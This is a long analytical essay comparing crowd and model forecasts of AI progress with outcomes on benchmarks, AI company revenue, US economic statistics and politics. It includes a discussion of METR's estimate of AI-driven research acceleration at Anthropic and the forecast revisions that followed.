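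METR's doubling times for these periods show how far off this kind of hedge can be. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3, and one that doubles every 3.5 months grows by a factor of 10.8. The geometric mean of the two is about 5.9. If the fast trend continues, a forecast of 5.9 is too low by a factor of 1.8, while a forecast based on the slow trend is too low by a factor of 3.3. If the slow trend returns, the forecast of 5.9 is too high by a factor of 1.8. Hedging is sensible for someone who considers the two trends equally likely, and a forecast that turns out too low is not evidence that they reasoned poorly.

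But many forecasters faced the same choice at the same time. If most of them hedge, the crowd's forecast will be too low when the fast trend continues, and averaging in more forecasters won't help. Todd also admits to a second error, thinking of benchmark scores in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. After correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts.

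A fixed rule avoids the second mistake but can still produce too slow a trend. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale with no upper limit, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *ECI frontier trend* lists a record of 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 and 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. A straight line through these two points rises by 14.9 points a year. It gives 158.5 for 5 March 2026, about three months later, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored almost exactly that. Extended to 9 November, the line gives 168.7, but Claude Fable 5.2, released that day, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's November newsletter. The line therefore predicted about 72% of the gain in the eleven months since December. It was also drawn in hindsight, and other starting points would give other slopes.

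### Crowd against crowd

On AI capability questions, two crowds sometimes differed more from each other than a crowd did from a model. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid 2025, and AI Digest's respondents gave a median forecast of 88% for the end of the year. These forecasts were close to each other, and both were too high. On FrontierMath, AI Digest's respondents expected 40% by the end of 2025. Several months later, with newer models available, most LEAP panelists expected less than Todd's 32% for the end of 2026, which put the two well-informed groups more than a year of progress apart. In the XPT, domain experts gave the AI results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, although the two groups had spent months reading each other's arguments.

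Whether crowds underestimate AI therefore depends on the crowd. Skill at geopolitical forecasting did not carry over to AI benchmarks, where superforecasters were among the worst in both Steinhardt's contest and the XPT. People who worked in AI or followed it closely did better, except in the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were all AI researchers. They had published at leading conferences but were not selected for following progress at the largest companies or for forecasting carefully.

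People close to the subject can also expect too much of AI. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of a convenience sample of public forecasts about that year, found that most had overestimated AI's advances. Its author warns that people who make striking short-range predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. AI Digest's respondents looked accurate in a year of rapid progress, and a slower year might have favoured the superforecasters.

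The gap between models was larger than either of these. For the end of 2026, the four-month trend in METR's horizons gave 6.4 hours and the simulation at the speed of *AI 2027* gave 120 hours, about 19 times as long. The four-month trend was the closest of the three forecasts on both METR's November figures and the higher September estimate. On the November figures, LEAP, the crowd forecast, came second and the simulation a distant third. On the September estimate, the simulation was narrowly behind the trend and LEAP came last. Whether the simulation beat the crowd therefore depends on a measurement that METR finds increasingly hard to make.

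Few other capability questions allow a comparison between formal models and crowd forecasts. The XPT scored two simple rules, but pooled the results across all subjects. The Metaculus tournament and the AI Digest survey scored only people. Apart from the time horizon, *AI 2027* contains no predictions for the benchmarks that the AI Futures Project now considers most important, because they did not yet exist. Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. If the organisers also entered a few fixed formulas, with the data period and scale chosen beforehand, a few dozen questions a year could show whether trend extrapolation, which did well in the XPT overall, also does well on AI.

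## Which came closer on revenue, the economy and politics

Benchmark scores depend mainly on what an AI can do, but AI's effects on the world also depend on what customers will pay, how firms reorganise their work and what the public notices. A method that predicts benchmarks well could therefore still predict these effects badly. Revenue forecasts are the easiest to test, because revenue grows along a curve that forecasters can extend and the results are known within months.

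### Revenue

Respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The same respondents' benchmark forecasts were mostly close.

The median forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, the product of two errors of about equal size. The survey gave current total revenue as $4.7 billion, but its figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, so respondents started from a number that was too low by a factor of 1.36. Revenue then grew by a factor of about 4.8, which was 1.4 times the 3.4 implied by the median forecast.

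Some respondents may have forecast full-year revenue instead of annualised revenue, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. Many simply expected revenue to double or triple.

A fitted trend might not have done better. If we treat the survey's total and the corrected total as four months apart, a trend through them grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and reaches $16 billion at the end of 2025, the same as the crowd's median. Two points are a poor basis for a trend, but forecasters had little other data because these companies had only recently started selling AI.

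Forecasts for 2026 were too low again. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The story overestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve in 2025 but underestimated revenue by a factor of 1.7.

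A simple formula came closer than *AI 2027* to the September revenue figure. The AI Futures Project's revenue trend starts at $20 billion in late 2025 and grows 4.1-fold a year. After nine months it reaches 20 × 4.1^0.75, or about $58 billion, which is 11% below Anthropic's actual revenue. The comparison favors the formula, because *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and relied on older data.

Even the formula underestimated the two companies' combined revenue. Starting from $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, growth by a factor of 4.1 a year gives about $69 billion by the end of July. Steady growth towards the superforecasters' $90 billion gives about $57 billion. The actual figure was higher than both, at $100 billion, even without xAI. If anything, Todd overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026. By October, Todd thought this might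 be too high, though still within the stated range.

Epoch AI points out that AI revenue has grown faster than sceptics predicted, contrary to the common view that AI becomes impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Use at work also grew faster than expected. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. But $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3% of the US economy's yearly output. AI companies could beat every revenue forecast for another year without visibly changing economic growth, so forecasts of growth need a separate argument.

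### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), which first circulated as a working paper in 2024. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. He uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that, for small changes, the economy's productivity gain equals the share of production affected multiplied by the average cost saving there.

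The working paper's version of the calculation goes as follows:

- AI could in principle help with or take over about 19.9% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI cuts the labour cost of such a task by 27%. Labour makes up about 57% of total costs, so the total cost falls by 15.4%.
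- The productivity gain is 0.046 × 0.154, or 0.71%, over ten years.

The productivity gain is about 0.07 percentage points a year. The GDP gain is somewhat larger because higher productivity also attracts investment, but it stays below 2% over the decade.

Each input is open to dispute. The 23%, for example, comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology from the language models firms now use. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with newer evidence on which jobs AI could affect and how much firms save, and estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035, about twice Acemoglu's.

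Acemoglu expects the share of tasks to stay small because he thinks AI learns easily only when success is simple to measure, as in transcribing a recording. It learns less well when a good result depends on context and may not be obvious for years, as in teaching a class or hiring the right person. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts this with the view of another economist, Anton Korinek, who thinks tasks range continuously from easy to hard and AI will keep mastering harder ones. Some of Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. AI Frontiers calls this a 25-fold difference from Acemoglu, but that compares a yearly rate with a ten-year total. The difference between the yearly rates is about 250-fold.

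### How GATE produces rapid growth

*GATE* (2025) describes a structural model that Epoch AI built to link AI development to the whole economy. In Acemoglu's calculation, the share of tasks that AI affects is a fixed input. In GATE, it grows through a cycle:

1. The economy invests part of its output in chips, data centres and research.
2. Developers use the extra computing power and better software to train more capable AI, which can do a larger share of tasks.
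3. The remaining computing power runs "digital workers" on those tasks. Their number on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person.
4. Output rises, which pays for more investment in AI.

The model also allows for bottlenecks. Unlimited AI accountants would not help a hospital that was short of nurses, and the same is true of an economy with some tasks that only people can do. Economists call this a Baumol effect. GATE represents it by combining the amounts of work done on all tasks, Tᵢ, into a total labour input T:

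T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, a shortage in one task limits the total, and a lower ρ makes that limit tighter. The default is −0.65.

The formula gives a limit on how much automation can achieve. Let f be the share of tasks that AI can do, and suppose that digital workers are so plentiful that those tasks never hold anything up. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each of these has 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour as before, and T rises to (1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ) times its original level. If nobody can change tasks, T rises only to (1 − f)^(1/ρ) times that level. With the default ρ, the limits are:

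| Share of tasks AI can do | People move to other tasks | Nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.14 times | 1.08 times |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

Bottlenecks therefore matter a great deal at first and much less once AI can do most tasks. Potlogea and Ho, who helped develop GATE, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that world growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated roughly 50% to 70%. They also ran the model with three added obstacles: workers who cannot change tasks, investors who are unsure how far automation will go, and developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research. Growth still reached 12% a year by the time AI had automated 40% of tasks.

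### Which assumption separates them

GATE assumes that AI spreads to more tasks than in Acemoglu's calculation and has a much larger effect on each one. We can change one assumption at a time to see how much each matters. The table shows the total rise in output if labour accounts for 57% of production, as in Acemoglu's calculation, and everything other than labour stays fixed.

| | 4.6% of tasks | 50% of tasks | All tasks |
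|---|---|---|---|
| AI cuts a task's cost by 15.4% | 0.7% | 7.7% | 15.4% |
| Digital workers are unlimited | 7% | 170% | no limit from labour |

Very fast growth requires both changes, because together they turn AI from a better tool into a workforce that the economy can manufacture. If AI affected every task but only made each one 15.4% cheaper, output would rise by about 15%, or 1.4% a year over a decade. If AI labour were unlimited but confined to Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks, output would rise by about 7%. Potlogea and Ho say the main lesson of research on explosive growth is that people can build AI labour much faster than the human population can grow.

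An analysis by RAND supports the same conclusion. RAND simulated a world in which AI only assists people and another in which AI can fully replace them. The economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in the second. RAND treats this as an upper bound because the simulation assumes that developers can make such AI safe and that firms adopt it successfully.

Someone who rejects GATE's conclusion therefore has to argue that AI will remain a tool, that it will stop at a small share of tasks, or that something outside the model will slow it down. The third argument has good support. GATE assumes that AI can eventually do every task, and it leaves out the robots that physical work would need. It also replaces competing companies with an imaginary planner who chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time.

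One of the model's outputs already looks badly wrong as a forecast. With default settings, the model puts the best amount for the world to invest in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion. Five of the largest American technology companies spent about $450 billion on capital projects that year, less than 2% of that amount. The default run also gives world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They designed the model to show how the economy might behave, not to predict numbers, and they are not sure what causes the gap in investment. The world may be investing too little, as they suggest, but investors may also know about obstacles that the model leaves out.

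### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) published the largest crowd forecast of these effects in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, far more than the AI researchers in earlier surveys did. But only about 3% of the invited experts finished it, and the economists who did were younger and less often cited than the invited economists overall. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference.

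Respondents forecast the US economy as they expected it to develop, and then under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate 47% and the rapid 14%.

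Although the economists expected considerable progress in AI, their median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5% a year, averaged over 2025 to 2029. This is only slightly above the recent rate of 2.4%, though most forecasts from governments and banks are nearer 2%. AI experts and superforecasters also forecast 2.5%. The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

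In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3% a year up to 2030 and 3.5% around 2050. AI experts expected faster growth around 2050, but still only 5.3%. The median economist also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by then. The richest tenth last held that much in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the study.

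The crowd and GATE therefore disagree even when they assume similar AI. In the rapid scenario, AI can do most tasks by 2030, and GATE would then give growth above 30% a year, about ten times the economists' figure. Part of the difference is that GATE assumes AI can be used for a task as soon as it is able to do it, while the economists expected firms to take years to adopt it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's charts of historical data may also have kept some respondents' forecasts too close to the past. The economists were far from certain, giving a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for annual growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario.

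### Where the economists disagree

Karger and colleagues also asked why the forecasts differed. Two economists might disagree about growth because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. They separated these causes with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread of the forecasts into the part due to each cause.

If we repeatedly chose a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, and then a growth rate from that economist's range, we would get a wide spread of growth rates. The table divides the spread for growth to 2030 into parts, and its last column expresses each part as a standard deviation.

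| Cause of the spread | Share of the variance | Typical size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure how the economy would do with given AI | 78.7% | 1.3 |
| Economists disagree about how it would do with given AI | 16.1% | 0.6 |
| Each economist is unsure how fast AI will progress | 4.9% | 0.3 |
| Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress | 0.3% | 0.1 |

Most of the spread comes from the economists' own stated uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. Their disagreements are overwhelmingly about how AI would affect the economy.

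The raw answers show why. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so moving from 6.7% to 20% changes an economist's overall forecast by about 0.13 points (0.133 × 1). Forecasts of growth within the rapid scenario varied much more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

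This also limits the finding, because disagreement about AI progress matters little to people who think that even rapid progress would barely change growth. If rapid progress meant growth of 23% a year, as in GATE's default run for 2027, the same difference in probability would change the overall forecast by almost three percentage points. The result describes disagreement among economists who are mostly cautious about AI's effects, so it does not explain the gap between Acemoglu and Epoch AI, who also make very different assumptions about AI itself.

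The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which will happen as disagreement about economics. The effect is probably modest, because growth in the two scenarios differs by only about 0.6 points. Respondents may also have imagined different AI when they read the same description. Karger and colleagues checked the written explanations and found that most people who departed from the rapid scenario did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

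### The official figures for late 2026

The table compares recent official statistics with the economists' median forecasts for 2030, though the statistics may not show who is right. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*.

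| | Late 2026 | Overall forecast | Slow AI | Moderate AI | Rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 4.3% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Unemployment | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

GDP growth is above even the rapid forecast, output per hour is close to the slow forecast, and unemployment is below all the forecasts.

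The growth figure covers one quarter, while the forecast is an average over 20 quarters (five years). One quarter at 4.3% instead of 2.5% raises that average by only 0.09 points. Axios attributed the upward revision partly to business investment in the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to GDP immediately, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. Such growth is consistent with GATE, in which investment comes before the benefits, but it would also occur if companies were overinvesting.

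Output per hour is a more direct test of whether AI helps people produce more, but the forecasts are too close together for one year's data to separate them. Output per hour was growing at 1.94% a year before the survey, and the latest figure is 2.1%. The difference of 0.16 points is more than twice the yearly effect that Acemoglu predicts, but it could be an ordinary fluctuation. The 2.1% was also at the low end of the past two years' range. Even if Acemoglu's forecast were exactly right, the effect would not be detectable in these statistics for many years.

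Economists gave the same unemployment forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios, so unemployment can't distinguish between them. More detailed employment data are also inconclusive. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

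The statistics count against the most extreme forecast, world growth of 23% in 2027. That would be more than five times the US rate in its strong third quarter, and the late 2026 figures show no sign of such a jump. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But Acemoglu, the economists and even some people who expect an explosion in the 2030s would all have made that forecast, so its success is weak evidence for any of their views.

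AI Frontiers suggests watching more specific measures that would change sooner. If AI can do only easily checked tasks, copywriters' wages should fall while nurses' and teachers' wages hold up. If it keeps moving into harder work, the gaps between occupations should narrow. In May 2026, AI Frontiers reported no such narrowing and considered the sceptics ahead for now.

### Public concern and politics

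Forecasters who follow AI closely have done worse at predicting how people react to it. AI Digest's survey asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The figure had been 0.45% for most of 2024. The median forecast was 2%, more than four times that figure, but the result was about 0.625%, or about 1.4 times the 2024 figure.

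Predicting no change would have been more accurate than the crowd here, unlike on the survey's benchmarks. Some respondents gave figures above 5% because they thought job losses and safety fears would alarm the public. Epoch AI suspects that many others just chose a small round number. It also concedes that the result looks like technologists' familiar tendency to overestimate how much their technology matters to everyone else. But the same respondents underestimated AI revenue by almost half, so they were not simply too excited about AI.

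Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar pattern in longer forecasts. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before joining the team behind *AI 2027*. Its technical predictions mostly held up. He expected text predictors to become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, then act as agents. His estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024 was also good.

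Its political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Kokotajlo expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological zones, and AI that changed people's political views. Looking back, Kokotajlo says the propaganda was less severe than feared and the prediction about persuasion was "probably just wrong". Nardo adds an example from another forecast. *AI 2027* has China bringing its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid 2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

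This is weak evidence by the standards of a forecasting tournament. Nardo relies on two scenarios that share an author, gives no probabilities or scores, and decides which predictions count as technical. A scenario also describes only one course of events, so several of its political details will be wrong even if its author judged the odds well. Nardo also cites *AI 2027* as evidence that politics is hard to forecast, since it was less precise than the 2021 scenario despite having more work behind it and a shorter period to cover. But its wide ranges may only mean that its authors had become more careful about stating their uncertainty.

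The explanation for the pattern is more convincing than the examples. Forecasters can extrapolate computing power and benchmark scores from years of regular measurements. They have no comparable data for predicting whether the US and China will negotiate over AI or whom voters will blame for lost jobs. Formal models usually leave these questions out. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If governments do slow it, the technical forecast could be right about everything it covers and still give the wrong date.

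Crowds should do better on political questions, given superforecasters' record on geopolitics. Few political forecasts about AI have resolved, but some soon will. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that the US would adopt each of six policies by the end of 2026. The median economist gave less than 1% to a universal basic income and to a guaranteed job for every adult who wants one, and 15% to a "Manhattan Project" for AI, with federal spending of about $120 billion a year. If the US adopts none of the six, these forecasts will get excellent Brier scores, but so will any forecast that simply assumed Congress would not act.

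## Whether a short-range record carries over to long-range questions

Most people who consult AI forecasts want to know about 2040 or 2100, but every score so far comes from questions that resolved within a few years. The XPT's organisers hoped to link short-range accuracy to long-range forecasts by checking whether the most accurate participants shared a view of the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The record therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI to the domain experts' 3%, or the reverse.

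This does not show that forecasting skill fades over long periods. Nobody knows which estimates for 2100 are right, so the institute could only compare short-range accuracy with long-range beliefs. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate short-range forecasters believe about 2100.

The test was also a weak one, because participants differed so little in skill. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. With only 38 questions, much of the difference between individuals must be luck, and luck hides correlations. If reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill, then

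observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

If the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk were 0.4, and skill accounted for a tenth of the variation in scores, the observed correlation would be about 0.13. Among 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the institute could not have detected one of 0.13.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030, and the two groups disagree sharply on one of them, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Both groups' Brier scores will be almost perfect if he doesn't and terrible if he does, at 0.98 for superforecasters and 0.83 for domain experts.

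A member of a crowd can miss a short-range question and leave a long-range forecast unchanged, because the two don't have to be consistent. In a structural model, the same inputs and equations produce both, so an early miss affects the later dates. The AI Futures Model had such a miss in autumn 2026.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

The evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would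 not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for unreleased models. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

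METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought that factors other than AI had mattered a good deal in late 2025, but subjectively estimated AI's share of the current acceleration at roughly 80%. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress takes a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If software normally supplies half of it and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software progress has to be three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If software supplies two thirds, it has to be 2.5 times as fast.

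Software progress depends on researchers and on the computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so the pace of software progress varies with the square root of researchers' speed. Tripling that pace would then require researchers to work nine times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be 4 to 9 times faster, and perhaps 10 times by now, because they have already used up the easier ideas. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them 12 times faster.

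### The miss and the revision

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Eighty percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is about the same (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from several versions of the AI Futures Model, each using one team member's inputs. The most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

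This miss matters more than a miss on a benchmark, because the effect of AI on the pace of research largely determines the model's later dates. The group had seen no sign of it in their other checks. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By November, they thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

By December 2025, when the AI Futures Project replaced its older model, it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research, partly by fixing the bug in the code. If METR is right, fixing the bug made the forecast less accurate.

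The modellers revised the forecast by filtering the simulated histories to match a speed-up of 1.7, a simple form of Bayesian updating. The equations and input ranges stay the same, but inputs that often lead to the observed result appear more often in the remaining histories. In the median remaining history, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is why the filtered model's date for replacing human researchers is as early as February 2027.

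Filtering on the November speed-up alone favours histories with very steep growth. The modellers also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, so the part of the speed-up above 1 had to rise from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. Most histories that passed the November test alone were growing faster than that, so the second condition moved the date later.

They also tried several simpler methods:

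| Method | AI can replace human researchers |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered on November only | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's small model of software feedback | during 2027 |
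| Staff reports of their own speed-up, extended exponentially | mid 2028 |

Davidson's model gives a date in 2027 only if better software alone can sustain runaway progress. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them start from the same recent acceleration or from data about the same company, and an error in those figures would shift several dates together.

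The team members' overall forecasts moved much earlier. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace human researchers before 2029. Lifland's median for the automated coder, an earlier milestone, was January 2030, and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. In November, all of them expected AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027, and they named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

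They are less sure why the model was wrong. They considered different inputs and changes to the model, and one of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that is nearly an automated coder. But they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. This leaves the new date in doubt, because filtering can correct a badly chosen input but can't add a missing cause. If something outside the model raised Anthropic's pace once, the filter will treat the rise as an effect of AI feedback and project further increases.

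### Doubts about the estimate

The model's error may also be smaller than it seems. The figure of 1.7 depends on the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, and neither is well known. The table uses the same logarithmic calculation as before.

| Overall acceleration | Speed-up from AI if its share is 80% | If its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
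| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

Outsiders cannot do much to narrow this range. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, notes that the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI. Everyone else therefore has to take the 80% on trust, and METR itself said that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

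The figure of 1.4 comes from METR's analysis of models from all developers, not just Anthropic's. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The blogger nostalgebraist, who spotted the weak point in biological anchors, offers a third explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. Anthropic may have had the same gain from training models to reason at length that OpenAI had earlier. OpenAI's progress on the public index also sped up about twofold in 2024, when it introduced such models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, and the industry's frontier never became four times as fast. AI coding assistants cannot explain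 OpenAI's acceleration, because they were not good enough in 2024.

The shape of the rise is uncertain too. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic built its Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. A forecaster using that fit should extend the faster growth but not the jump, which may never recur.

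The most developed objection concerns computing power for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that it did not rule out experiment compute. A company whose researchers became much faster would have strong reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's calculation, researchers' speed multiplied by experiment compute has to rise ninefold for software progress to triple. If experiment compute is already at twice its usual trend, researchers need to be only 4.5 times as fast. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once experiment compute is included.

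Supporters of the higher share could answer that Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, so AI deserves some of the credit. That is a fair account of the past year, but it does less to support a forecast of runaway progress, because a company cannot copy chips and power stations the way it copies software.

Tadepalli also doubts what Anthropic's staff say about their own speed. In the formula used for this argument, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Making researchers seven times faster therefore multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Giving up 91% of the company's experiment compute would slow progress by about the same factor, and Tadepalli suspects that few researchers would accept that trade. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute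 to keep the latest AI instead of using GPT-5.2. This implies that the latest AI makes them only about 1.3 times faster. That figure understates the total benefit of AI because the comparison is with an older model rather than with no AI, and the two companies may differ.

Anthropic's estimates fit METR's better than these objections suggest. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A substantial acceleration is therefore likely, and a factor of 1.7 is one of several reasonable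 estimates of its size.

### How the panel revised

LEAP has one question that shows how its members' long-range views have changed. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the panel forecast AI's importance in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 that of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 that of a millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 compares with the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the mean expected level among people who answered both times:

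| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts the most and ended close to the experts. In 2025 they most often chose "technology of a decade" as the likeliest level, and by 2026 they most often chose "technology of a century". Although the average changes were small, about 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

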